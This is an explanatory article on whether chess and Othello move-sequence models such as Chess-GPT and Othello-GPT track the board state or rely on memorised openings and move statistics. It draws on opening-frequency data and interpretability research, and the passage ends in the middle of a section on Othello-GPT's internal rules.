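# Memorised openings and move statistics as shortcuts in chess and Othello sequence models

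## What does a model that sees only moves have to work out?

A chess or Othello sequence model is a neural network that learns to continue a game from the written list of its moves. Like a large language model, it trains by predicting what comes next from everything so far. It receives no picture of the board, list of the pieces or rules. Researchers find such models useful because the game the text describes is small and exactly known. Any chess program can replay a list of moves and report where every piece stands, so each prediction can be checked against a right answer, which is rarely possible with ordinary language.

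Two models matter most in what follows. Both are transformers, the network design behind modern language models. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT on 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. Chess-GPT is different from *ChessGPT* (2023), a language model for chess that also comes in a chat version.

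### From a game record to tokens

A transformer takes in tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. An Othello board has 64 squares, and the four in the middle hold discs from the start, so naming one of the other 60 describes a move completely. Li and colleagues therefore used a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each of those squares. Nothing in the input shows that B4 and C4 are neighbours, so the model has to learn even the layout of the board from the games.

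In chess, UCI notation (Universal Chess Interface, a standard for chess software) gives a move's starting square and then its destination, so e2e4 means that whatever stands on e2 goes to e4. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) makes each square one token, so the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 becomes six tokens: e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3. The notation names a piece only when a pawn promotes, which adds a third token to the move. Chess-GPT uses the notation of chess books, one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters. In that notation, Nf3 means "knight to f3", which names the piece but, like most moves, leaves out its starting square. With either notation, the model has to infer the missing information from the earlier moves.

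A ply is one move by one player, so a full chess move is two plies. The model's only input is the prefix, which is the list of plies so far. From the prefix, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all tokens x in all games. This formula has no term for legality, so illegal moves become improbable only because no game in the training set contains one.

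Some chess networks receive the board position directly. *Chessformer* (2026), for instance, takes the 64 squares as input, each with any piece on it. A model that gets only moves has to reconstruct the position from them or find a way to do without it.

### The rules that make the past matter

Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. All the enemy discs caught this way flip. A move that flips nothing is illegal.

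Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can reply with C6, because D5 is on the diagonal between C6 and the one remaining white disc, on E4. The disc on D5 turns white again. It has changed colour twice in two plies, but D5 does not appear in the game record, "C5 C6". If Black had opened with E3 instead, C6 would have been illegal, because the only white disc would have been on D5, next to C6, with no black disc between them.

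An Othello model can easily work out which squares are full. Discs never leave the board, so the full squares are the four in the middle and those named in the moves so far. The colours are harder to work out because each depends on the whole sequence of captures.

In chess, the difficulty is mostly in tracking pieces that moved long ago or have never moved. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of the prefix e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by the single token f1. The legal continuations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. Neither f1 nor g2 appears in the prefix, so the model has to work out that f1 still holds its original bishop and g2 its original pawn. It also has to work out that bishops move diagonally and that the first move cleared e2.

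Some rules depend on moves from further back in the game. A player may not leave the king in check (under attack), and the attacking piece may be at the far end of a line and not have moved for thirty plies. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is legal only if neither piece has moved. A rook that leaves h1 on ply 15 and returns on ply 31 rules out castling on that side for the rest of the game, although the board looks the same as if it had never moved. An en passant capture, which takes a pawn that has just advanced two squares, is legal only on the ply immediately after that advance.

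Some of these requirements are harder to learn than others. Toshniwal and colleagues classified their models' illegal predictions on 1,000 test prompts. With 15,000 training games, 168 predictions did not fit the type of piece on the starting square, 48 passed through another piece and 40 left the king in check. With 200,000 games, the counts fell to 1, 10 and 12. With more data, errors about the piece on a single square fell faster than errors that depend on several pieces at once.

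### Board state and state tracking

The board state is everything about the current position that determines which moves are legal. It consists of the piece or disc on each square, the side to move and, in chess, the castling and en passant rights. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark in which networks must output the state after every ply, represents it with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the rest, including two move counters. The definition here excludes the counters because they do not affect which moves are legal.

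Let S₀ be the starting position, mₜ the ply at time t, and δ the rules that turn one position into the next. The position after ply t is then Sₜ = δ(Sₜ₋₁, mₜ), so the list of moves determines the final state, as *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) states formally. The legal moves depend on the prefix only through Sₜ, so two move orders that reach the same position (a transposition) must allow the same moves. For example, the prefixes e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 and g1f3 e7e5 e2e4 are different strings with the same legal replies.

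State tracking means computing Sₜ from the prefix by a method that is correct for any legal sequence, however unusual. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give as their simplest example working out whether a light is on from a list of switch flips. Chess is one of the hard cases. They prove that tracking a chessboard from UCI moves is at least as hard as tracking shuffles of five objects. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do either for sequences of unlimited length.

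Real games end, and the proof relies on specially built positions, so it does not rule out a transformer that tracks ordinary games perfectly well. But it casts doubt on the obvious method, which is to update the board one ply at a time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that this would take a transformer as many layers as the game has plies, up to 60 in Othello, and Othello-GPT has eight. More recently, Walker and Lyons found that small transformers (about 3 and 8 million parameters) did much worse at reconstructing chess states than recurrent networks, which update a running memory move by move. Those transformers had the correct state as their training target, which a next-move predictor does not.

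### Three ways to the same move

After the prefix e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5, the Spanish opening, a standard reply is a7a6, which attacks the bishop. A model might recall this move. The five plies form a known line, a sequence from the start of the game that occurs many times in the training games, and the network may have stored what tends to follow it.

The model might instead use move-sequence statistics, which describe which moves tend to follow which. For example, the ply a7a6 often comes soon after f1b5, even in games whose other moves differ, and a model can apply that regularity to a prefix that never occurred in training. The remaining possibility is state tracking, in which the model computes that a black pawn stands on a7, that a6 is empty and that the black king is not in check, and then chooses among the legal moves in that position.

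A model that computes the board and one that has only memorised the Spanish opening both output a7a6. They would also agree on a thousand more tests of that opening, so accuracy on a common opening cannot show whether a model computes the board.

If Black plays d7d6 instead of b8c6, the bishop's move to b5 is check, because c6 and d7, the squares between the bishop and the king, are both empty. The reply a7a6 is now illegal because it leaves the king in check. A statistic based only on the last ply fails here. One that also takes d7d6 into account may well succeed, and so may recall, since people play this line too. Distinguishing recall and move statistics from working out the position requires prefixes that no training game contains and on which the usual regularities point to a wrong move. Such prefixes are most likely to be found among those that lead to out-of-distribution positions,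 meaning legal positions of a kind that is rare or absent in the training games.

The general problem is older than these models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the shapes changed places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the corners and ignored the shapes. They distinguish three kinds of solution. Some work only on the training examples, shortcuts also work on new examples of the same kind, and the intended solution also works on different kinds.

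The lower end of that scale is less distinct in board games. Memorising normally fails on new examples, but a new human game usually begins with old moves, which a model can predict by recall even when the test games are unseen. Walker and Lyons therefore warn that good results on held-out human games may come from memorised openings or from likely arrangements of pieces. It makes sense to count both recall and move-sequence statistics as shortcuts, because they work on the usual games without computing what the answer depends on under the rules. A network could also combine methods within a game, recalling the opening and tracking the board later on.

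### A legal move or a person's move?

How much a shortcut can achieve also depends on what counts as a good prediction. When moves are chosen at random from the legal ones, a random-game model can predict only which moves are legal, so it does best by spreading its probability over all of them. A human-game model does better by putting most of its probability on the few moves that people tend to play.

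Toshniwal and colleagues measured separately how often a model predicts the player's move and how often it predicts a legal one. They gave the model a prefix of 51 to 100 plies that did not occur in training, followed by the starting square of the next move, and had it predict the destination. The model trained on 200,000 games predicted the player's actual destination in 52.0% of cases and a legal one in 97.7%. Picking at random among the legal squares would have matched the player about 20% of the time. When the prompt gave the starting square of a movable piece other than the one the player moved, the share of legal predictions fell to 91.9%. The rules were the same in both tests, but the second required moves that people seldom have reason to play.

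The second figure, 97.7%, is a legal-move rate, meaning the share of a model's top predictions that are legal in the true position. It is averaged over whichever positions the tester picked. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) set a stricter standard. They call a model sound only if its chosen move is legal after every legal move sequence that can be continued. None of the chess models they trained met this standard.

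They also note that next-token training on good games gives a model no way to distinguish an illegal move from a merely bad one, since both are missing from the data. A low probability for a strange but legal move is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost track of the board. Opening frequencies are proper evidence for predicting what a person will play, because people memorise openings too. These frequencies become a shortcut when someone takes the resulting accuracy as a sign that the model has worked out the position.

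### Looking inside the network

Outputs alone leave many questions about a model unanswered, so researchers also examine its computation. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (512 in both Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT) and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers by adding its output to them. The numbers at any stage are called activations. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, using several attention heads that work in parallel.

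A probe is a small classifier trained to read the board state from a model's activations. Karvonen used one for each square, with thirteen possible answers: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board state, but not that the model's predictions depend on it.

To test whether a model relies on a pattern in its activations, researchers use an intervention: they change the activations during a run and see how the prediction changes. Karvonen, for example, subtracted the pattern for "pawn on c2" and left the list of moves unchanged. If the model relies on that pattern, its next moves should be legal on a board without the pawn.

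An ablation removes a component or a direction in the activations. According to the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers usually ablate a component by replacing its values with zeros or with their average over many inputs. Other heads can sometimes compensate for the loss, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component was unused.

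## How repetitive are human games, and how soon does a game become new?

The crudest shortcut is a lookup table that stores every prefix in the training games with the moves that followed it. Given a new game, it finds the identical prefix and returns the move that people played most often from there. A transformer may not contain anything this orderly, but the table's accuracy is a useful baseline, because any accuracy above it must come from something other than recalling whole known lines.

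That score depends on how often the table finds a match and how far people agree on the next move. Prefix coverage, C(t), is the share of test prefixes of length t that also occur in the training games. Once a game has left the training record it cannot return, because every longer prefix contains the new one. Next-move uncertainty measures how much people's choices vary after a prefix they share. For a single prefix x it is

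H(x) = −Σ p(m | x) log₂ p(m | x),

where p(m | x) is the share of games that continue with move m. H(t) is the average over all prefixes of length t, weighting each by its number of games. If everyone plays the same move, the uncertainty is 0 bits. Two equally popular moves give 1 bit, and four give 2. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) applies the same formula, Shannon's entropy, to blitz games on Lichess to measure how varied a player's openings are.

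### Popular lines and rare ones

Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, counted how often opening lines occur in 1.4 million games from the ScidBase collection. They wrote each game as a string of up to 40 plies and sorted the strings alphabetically to group games with the same beginning. A line's popularity is the number of games that begin with it. When they pooled lines of every length, the number of lines with popularity n fell roughly as 1/n² (the fitted exponent was 2.05). This corresponds to Zipf's law, which also describes word counts. The hundredth most popular line has about a tenth as many games as the tenth.

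Lines of a single length follow a power law too, but with an exponent that rises with depth. For lines of d plies in a collection of N games, a simple version of their model gives

α(d) ≈ 1 + (d − 1) / ln N.

With 1.4 million games, the exponent is about 1.2 at ply 4, 2 at ply 15 and 2.5 at ply 22. Once it passes 2, most games belong to lines that few people have played, rather than to a small number of popular ones. At ply 12, the most popular 23% of lines still account for 80% of the games. Ten times as many games would move this boundary only 2.3 plies deeper, because its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of games. For the 16 million Lichess games used to train Chess-GPT, the formula gives a boundary between plies 17 and 18.

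Other collections show the same pattern. In *A study of memory effects in a chess database* (2015), Schaigorodsky, Perotti and Billoni found only 6,279 different four-ply lines in 1.4 million games from 1998 to 2007, although the rules allow 197,281. Their fitted exponents rise from 1.10 at ply 1 to 1.59 at ply 4, which is steeper than the formula predicts, so the formula's exact values deserve some caution. *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) reports that exponents also rise with depth in Go. *Quantifying the complexity and similarity of chess openings* notes that chess openings also follow Heaps' law, which means the number of different lines keeps growing with the size of the collection, but more and more slowly.

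It is tempting to read Zipf's law as a sign of memorisation. But Blasius and Tönjes show that the exponent of 2 appears whenever a large set keeps splitting into parts by the same rule, almost regardless of what the rule is. What is particular to chess is how uneven the splits are. Take a line, and let r be the share of its games that continue with a given move. If one picks a game from the line at random, the share r of the move it follows has the density

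q(r) = 2 / (π√(1 − r²)).

Blasius and Tönjes found this curve at every depth they examined. It is nearly flat over most of its range and climbs steeply near r = 1, so it is common for almost all the games in a line to continue with the same move.

Under the fitted curve q, the next-move uncertainty (the average of −log₂ r) is exactly 1 bit. Only the most popular move can have a share above one half, and two-thirds of the curve's weight lies above one half. A lookup table that always returns the most popular move is therefore right at least two times in three, averaged over lines. The fit leaves out lines with fewer than 100 games, so both figures apply only where the table has plenty of examples.

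One bit is very little for a chess position. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) uses 32.3 as the average number of legal moves, which would give 5 bits if all were equally likely. It also cites an older estimate by de Groot, Gobet and Jongman, who used a different method and got 1 bit per ply for the first 40 plies of master games.

Games also repeat because players copy lines that are in fashion. Schaigorodsky and colleagues reproduced the statistics of their database with a model in which each new game either introduces a new line or copies an old one, favouring recently played lines. If players do favour recent lines, test games from the same period as the training games will overlap with them more than test games from another decade.

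This repetition also affects what a network learns. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that transformers trained on annotated positions from human games did better on chess puzzles when every position appeared equally often in training than when positions appeared at their natural frequencies. Those networks learned from board states rather than move sequences, but the result suggests that training on thousands of copies of the same opening is inefficient.

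### One opening, ply by ply

The most popular four-ply line in Schaigorodsky and colleagues' database is e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, which begins nearly 7.8% of the games, or about 109,000. The Spanish, the Giuoco Piano and the Scotch all start this way. A share of 7.8% after four plies is 0.92 bits per ply, so on average about 53% of the games continued along the line at each ply, close to the halving that Blasius and Tönjes's curve implies.

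The table below follows a typical continuation. The figures for plies 0 and 4 come from the database. The others are estimates, which assume that the number of games following the line keeps halving at every ply.

| Plies played | Games still on the line | What lookup can offer for the next ply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400,000 (counted) | Reliable frequencies |
| 4 | 109,000 (counted) | Reliable frequencies |
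| 8 | 6,800 | Reliable frequencies |
| 12 | 430 | Good frequencies for the main replies |
| 14 | 110 | About the limit of the fitted curve |
| 16 | 27 | A few games for each reply |
| 18 | 7 | The choices of a few players |
| 21 | Fewer than 1 | Nothing |

Over the first 14 plies, the table should predict at least two-thirds of the moves correctly, or about nine. Its accuracy then becomes erratic, because with only seven games to draw on, the most popular reply may be one that two players happened to choose. After about ply 20 it gives no prediction. The average game in Chassy and Gobet's sample lasts 79 plies, so the table can't predict roughly three-quarters of the moves in such a game.

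Individual lines can differ a lot from this average. Nearly all games continue the same way when there is an obvious recapture, but they may split up within a single ply in a quiet position with several sensible developing moves. Schaigorodsky and colleagues also measured how quickly the number of different lines grows. At ply 4 there are about 3.5 continuations for each line, and by ply 25 the ratio has fallen to about 1. Players still have choices at that point, but almost every line consists of a single game, which has only one continuation.

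### Where games leave the record

Chassy and Gobet measured how long people stay on known lines by comparing 76,562 games from 2008 with the tree of opening theory in the chess program Fritz. The players were rated between 1600 and 2399 on the Elo scale of playing strength. On average, they followed theory for 16.8 plies, or 21% of the game. The weakest group (below 1800) left it after 14.3 plies and the masters (2200 and above) after 18.0. The tree differs from a training set because it includes moves from published analysis as well as games. Some players may also have found a theoretical move without having learned it.

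Walker and Lyons searched actual training data, 9.95 million Lichess games from March 2025, for the prefixes of 10,000 games from April. They found 17.2% of the prefixes, counting the empty one at the start of each game. On average, a game matched one in the training data for about 11 of its 69 plies. Games of random legal moves matched for only about 3 plies.

A lookup table can predict a ply correctly only if a training game begins with the same moves, up to and including that ply. By their counts, this is true of 110,604 of the 689,713 plies in the test games, so a table built from those training games could predict at most 16% of them correctly. A model that does much better over whole games must be using something besides exact recall.

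The Lichess games also diverge faster than the ScidBase games. For ten million games to fall to none in about 11 plies, the number of matching games must shrink roughly fourfold at each ply, an uncertainty of about 2 bits. Part of the difference arises because the Lichess count continues down to single games, whereas Blasius and Tönjes stopped at 100. Player strength probably matters too, since most games in Karvonen's Lichess data are by players rated between 1550 and 1930, and Chassy and Gobet found that weaker players leave opening theory sooner.

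Grandmasters' games overlap for longer. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which trains chess language models on the games of ten leading grandmasters, examines about 61,000 of their games. At move 30 (probably ply 30, since the average game has about 90 "moves"), 3.5% of the sequences still match another game. About 60% of these repeats come from a single player's own repertoire and 40% from lines shared between players. When a test set contains other games by players in the training set, as this one does, it may therefore include openings that the same players used in the training games.

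Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that, in a sample of 100 games played by Chess-GPT, none matched a game in the training set by the tenth full move (20 plies). This is good evidence that the model was not replaying whole games, but the sample is too small to exclude rare repeats. If 3% of all the model's games were copies at that depth, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The check also doesn't show when each game became new, because a game that is unique at ply 20 may have followed a known line for the first 15 plies.

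Karvonen adds that the result is unsurprising, because there are more possible chess games than atoms in the universe. But how often games repeat depends less on the number of possible games than on how people choose their moves. Of Walker and Lyons's 10,000 test games, all at least ten full moves long, five appeared in full in the training set.

### When does a position count as well known?

Researchers who test commercial language models cannot search the training data, so they have to estimate which positions are familiar to the model. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) counts a position as familiar if it has appeared at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database. The database holds more than 2.7 million games since 1952 by players rated 2200 or higher.

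They describe their threshold of 1,000 appearances as heuristic and chose it after trying others. A threshold of 100 let in too many little-studied positions, and 10,000 left too few to test. One thousand appearances correspond to about one game in 2,700. A line would fall to that share after 11 or 12 plies if half its remaining games left it at each ply. Most of their familiar positions probably come earlier than that, because their search works outwards from the starting position and stops at 500. Positions above the threshold are almost certainly in a model's training data, but a position with ten appearances could be there too.

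Pleiss and colleagues also generated 50 games to find when games become new. They repeatedly chose one of the chess engine Stockfish's three highest-rated moves and looked up every resulting position in the database. Coverage was high at first but fell quickly, and new positions were common after the ninth full move (18 plies). This fits the estimates from human play, although 50 engine games are a small and unusual sample. Pleiss and colleagues note that some modern main lines extend past move 30. A fixed-ply cut-off would therefore count some well-known positions as new, so searching the training games directly is safer wherever the data are available.

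### Known lines in Othello

There is less evidence for Othello. A common rule of thumb is that the opening lasts 10 to 20 moves (one ply each) in a game of at most 60. That would be up to a third of the game, compared with the 21% that Chassy and Gobet found in chess.

By Karvonen's count, about 130,000 human games were available for Othello-GPT, compared with 20 million random ones. If Othello games diverge as chess games do, Blasius and Tönjes's formula puts the boundary between popular and rare lines at about ply 13 for a collection of 130,000 games. They report similar power laws in other board games, so the estimate is plausible, but only a count of Othello games could confirm it.

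Black has four legal first moves in Othello (C5, D6, E3 and F4 in the layout described earlier), and they are equivalent because rotating or reflecting the board turns any one of them into any other. Database compilers can therefore rotate or reflect every game so that it starts with the same move. This loses nothing of interest to a player, but it has a larger effect on a sequence model. The first ply becomes trivial to predict, and a model trained only on such games may give the other three first moves almost no probability, although they are legal, because none of its training games start with them. Anyone comparing models trained on different Othello collections needs to know whether the compilers aligned the games in this way.

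Even random Othello games contain repeated openings, because the game starts with few options. The rules allow about 390,000 different sequences of eight plies and about 25 million of ten. Among 20 million random games, an eight-ply sequence occurs about 50 times on average, and a ten-ply sequence less than once. A lookup table built from these games would contain most test prefixes of up to eight plies. It would be of little use for guessing the next move, since every legal move is equally likely, but every move it listed would be legal.

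### New games with old patterns

A game that no longer matches any recorded game still resembles other games. To illustrate a novelty, Chassy and Gobet suppose that White plays a2a4 after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6. If no earlier game contained those five plies, the lookup table would have no matching entry for the rest of the game. Yet only one pawn stands on an unusual square, and the other 31 pieces are where they were in those 109,000 database games. Black's natural reply, g8f6, is still legal and as sensible as before.

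Many features of a position change slowly. Pawns never move backwards, so a pawn structure from the opening can last well into the middle of the game. A castled king often stays behind its pawns for a long time, and knights and bishops go to the same good squares in many games. According to Pleiss and colleagues, pawn structures account for most of a chess position's familiarity. Ten random moves by each side usually produced a position that was not in the database but still had typical pawn structures and early piece development. They therefore created their least familiar positions by placing the pieces on random squares and using fewer pawns.

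Chassy and Gobet draw a similar distinction for human players between a memorised opening move, which is useful in only one position, and a pattern of pieces, which is useful in any position that contains it. They estimate that a master has learned about 100,000 opening moves, and cite an estimate that a master can recognise 300,000 small groups of pieces.

A sequence model can pick up such patterns from the move list. White castles kingside with e1g1, which also brings the rook to f1 and leaves e1 empty. The move f1e1 is then normally legal, whatever the opening was, until something occupies e1, the rook leaves f1 or White is in check.

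Different move orders can also lead to the same position. *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings* (2026) cuts each line in a catalogue of named opening variations at ten plies, which leaves 682 different move sequences that lead to only 619 positions. In Walker and Lyons's test games, 22.5% of the positions occurred in the training games with the same castling and en passant rights, compared with 17.2% of the prefixes. The 22.5% figure still understates how closely the test positions resemble the training positions, because a position counts as new if even one pawn is on a different square.

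Removing every known prefix from a test therefore defeats the lookup table but leaves most move-sequence statistics intact.

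## How can a transformer predict moves without computing the board?

An exact lookup table can't predict moves in a game whose move sequence it doesn't contain, but a transformer can also use much looser regularities. These range from partial recall of a line, to statistics about recent moves, to rules about single squares that come close to tracking the board state. Several of these can be distinguished by making one small change to a common opening.

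### One bishop, two boards

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, a common reply is f1b5. If White's first move is g2g3 instead and the other three plies stay the same, f1b5 is illegal because the pawn on e2 blocks the bishop. The bishop can play f1g2 because the g-pawn has moved, whereas after the e4 prefix that move is illegal because a pawn still stands on g2.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs of boards like these and two moves, A and B. A is legal only on the first board, and B only on the second. On each board, the test subtracts the model's score for B from its score for A. A correct model should give a positive difference on the first board and a negative one on the second. A predictor that ignores the board gives the same difference on both, so it never scores the legal move higher on both boards.

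Each transformer layer processes a prefix with two operations. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one as a weighted average. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then combines this information using many neurons, 2,048 per layer in Othello-GPT. Each neuron adds up its inputs with learned weights and produces a large output only if the sum is high enough. For simplicity, the examples below treat each ply as a single token, although UCI notation uses two.

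### Matching the prefix, or only the end of it

A transformer can recall a whole opening line by using attention heads that each look back a fixed distance and copy an earlier ply to the current token. A neuron can then test for the combination. Suppose the neuron receives 1 for each ply of e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 that is in its usual place, and activates only when the sum is above 3.5. It then activates only when all four plies match, and its output can raise the probability of f1b5.

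Exact recall never produces an illegal move, because every recorded reply was legal in the same position. After the g3 prefix, it gives whatever people played there, probably f1g2, or nothing if the line is missing from the training games. But if training lowers the threshold from 3.5 to 2.5, three matching plies are enough to activate the neuron. It becomes useful in many new games, but it also supports f1b5 after the g3 prefix. A network's memory for openings may well be approximate in this way, in which case it can fail on positions that merely resemble known ones.

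An n-gram model deliberately looks only at the end of the prefix. It predicts a move m from the n − 1 plies before it, which form the context c:

p(m | c) = (number of times m follows c) / (number of times any move follows c).

With n = 4, the context is e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 on both boards. Most games containing that sequence began with e2e4, so the model predicts f1b5 both times. A longer context would include the first ply, but long contexts soon become as rare as whole prefixes. A bishop's path can also depend on a pawn that moved forty plies earlier. Toshniwal and colleagues' models performed worse when they could attend only to recent moves.

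Transformers can easily do the copying that n-grams require. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note, identifies one attention head in Othello-GPT that mostly copies from one ply back and another that mostly copies from two plies back. N-grams are also practical chess predictors by themselves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) trains seven of them, one for each rating group, on games from July 2024 and tests each on all seven groups' games from August. It uses n-grams partly because they need little memory or computing power. N-grams use only the sequence of moves, so any move they predict correctly can be predicted without computing the board.

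Even counting single moves helps with prediction. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* ranks moves by how often each side plays them in games without checks. In 1,533 test positions, the highest-ranked legal reply was the player's actual move 40.5% of the time, compared with 29.0% for a random legal reply. But the test made prediction much easier by considering only legal replies, and the 29.0% suggests that there were usually just a few of them.

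*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports that, on ordinary text, a transformer's top prediction often agrees with some n-gram rule computed from the training data. Some of these rules skip part of the context. For each prediction, the method picks the rule closest to the transformer's output, which makes agreement easier to find. The paper calls its rules descriptions rather than explanations.

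### Which moves have occurred, in any order

An attention head that attends evenly to the whole prefix produces an average of all the plies. From this average, an MLP can read which moves have occurred and how often, but not in what order. The g3 prefix contains no move from e2, so a neuron that responds to that absence can block f1b5, and another that responds to g2g3 can promote f1g2. The prediction is then right on both boards, although nothing in the network represents a bishop or a diagonal.

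This works only if the absence of e2e4 is enough to rule out f1b5. If the network just adds up evidence, the plies e7e5, g1f3 and b8c6, which all favour f1b5, may outweigh that absence.

Ignoring move order becomes a problem when several pieces capture on the same square. After the prefix e2e4 d7d5 b1c3 g8f6 e4d5, the moves f6d5 c3d5 d8d5 leave a black queen on d5. The same three moves in the order d8d5 c3d5 f6d5 leave a black knight there instead. If White then plays d2d4, the queen can move to e4 but not b4, and the knight can move to b4 but not e4. Both games contain the same set of moves, so that set alone isn't enough to determine which of these replies is legal.

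In Othello, such a record is enough to find the empty squares, and *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes how the model finds them. For each of the 60 playable squares, one neuron in layer 0 (the first of eight) activates when a player has just put a disc there. At later plies, attention heads retrieve the information that the square is full. The note traces this process in detail for discs placed one and two plies ago. For older discs, it relies on the attention patterns, which show that some heads attend to all of one player's moves and others to all of the opponent's.

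Early attempts to generate Othello games with general language models failed partly on this simpler task. In *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)*, Miller Noever and Noever (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 championship games, and its longest game reached 43 of 60 moves before an illegal one. GPT-3, which they only prompted, reached 27. GPT-3's illegal moves included placing discs on occupied squares and placing discs that captured nothing. Othello-GPT, trained on millions of games, later had an illegal top prediction only about 0.01% of the time.

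### What is usual at this point in the game

A transformer also receives the position of each token in the sequence. An MLP can use that number alone, without attending to the moves, to learn what is common at each stage of a game. After four plies of a human game, e2 is usually empty and g2 usually holds a pawn. These statistics favour f1b5 over f1g2 on both boards, which is wrong after the g3 prefix.

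Othello-GPT contains neurons that could help it guess moves without computing the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024) describe "clock neurons", which respond to the move number almost regardless of which moves came before. The move number helps predict moves in Othello because edge and corner squares are rarely playable early on, and no corner is playable in the first few moves. The researchers suspect that clock neurons make moves more or less likely according to the stage of the game, but they did not establish how the model uses them.

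Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their chess models suddenly became unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the limit in the training data. They take this as a sign that the models lack a board representation that is independent of game length. The failure could also come from the models' GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence. Training never adjusts the vectors beyond the longest game, so a model that tracked the board perfectly up to that point could still fail after it.

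### Rules for single squares

A more accurate method is to find, for each square, the latest ply in which it appears. If a piece arrived on that ply, it is still there, and if a piece left, the square is empty. If the square never appears, it is unchanged from the starting position. An attention head can do this by attending most strongly to the latest mention of a particular square.

No move in the g3 prefix starts or ends on e2, so the pawn is still there, and g2 is empty because the last move involving it was made from that square. One neuron can then check that f1 holds a bishop and that e2, d3, c4 and b5 are empty, and another can make the corresponding check for f1g2. These checks give the right result on both boards. The method also handles the captures on d5, because it treats the last piece to arrive on a square as the one occupying it.

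Working out what kind of piece arrived is harder. UCI notation does not name the piece, so the network has to trace it back to its starting square. If it traces one move per layer, a twelve-layer network cannot trace a piece that has moved fifteen times. The shape of a move often identifies the piece sooner. For example, only a knight can go from g1 to f3, but a bishop, queen, king or capturing pawn could move one square diagonally.

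Some moves are exceptions because they also change squares they don't name. When White castles with e1g1, the rook goes from h1 to f1, and an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square other than the two in the move. A network can learn extra rules for these cases. Once it has learned them all, its rules for single squares together give the correct board.

Toshniwal and colleagues' results suggest that locating the pieces is easier than working out where they can go. They trained one version of their model with the piece's letter added to 15% of the moves, so that they could later prompt it with a letter such as N and check which square it predicted. With 200,000 training games, it always predicted a legal starting square for the type of piece the player moved next, and did so 99.6% of the time for other types. The destination squares it predicted were legal 97.0% of the time, about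 the same as for the model trained without piece letters, and nearly all the errors involved several pieces at once.

In their plain model, illegal moves through other pieces were longer on average than legal moves. They suggest that the models may have "mimicked" the rules on blocked paths and check from the training games instead of learning them in general. A network can therefore track pieces almost perfectly and still use shortcuts to decide how they may move.

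The table shows what each mechanism gives on the two boards from the start of the section.

| What the mechanism uses | After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 | After g2g3 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prefix | f1b5 | A recorded reply, probably f1g2, or nothing |
| The last three plies | f1b5 | f1b5, which is illegal |
| The moves played, in any order | f1b5 | f1g2, if the missing e-pawn move acts as a veto |
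| The usual board after four plies | f1b5 | f1b5, which is illegal |
| The latest mention of each square | f1b5 is legal, f1g2 is not | f1g2 is legal, f1b5 is not |

If a model predicted an illegal f1b5 after g2g3, that would be good evidence that it uses a shortcut. A legal prediction would be much weaker evidence that it tracks the board state, because a model could also produce one through exact recall or from an unordered record of the moves.

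### The rules inside Othello-GPT

The most detailed search for local rules inside a game model is by jylin04 and colleagues. They studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on games of random legal moves, so it had no popular openings to memorise or strategy to imitate. Their results concern how such a model works out the consequences of the rules, and are not direct evidence about the recall of human openings.

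Earlier researchers had found directions in the model's activations that correspond to the state of each square. The model represents colours relative to the player about to move, so each square is "mine", "theirs" or empty. Researchers could then use these directions to look for neurons that push the model's representation of a square towards one of these states.

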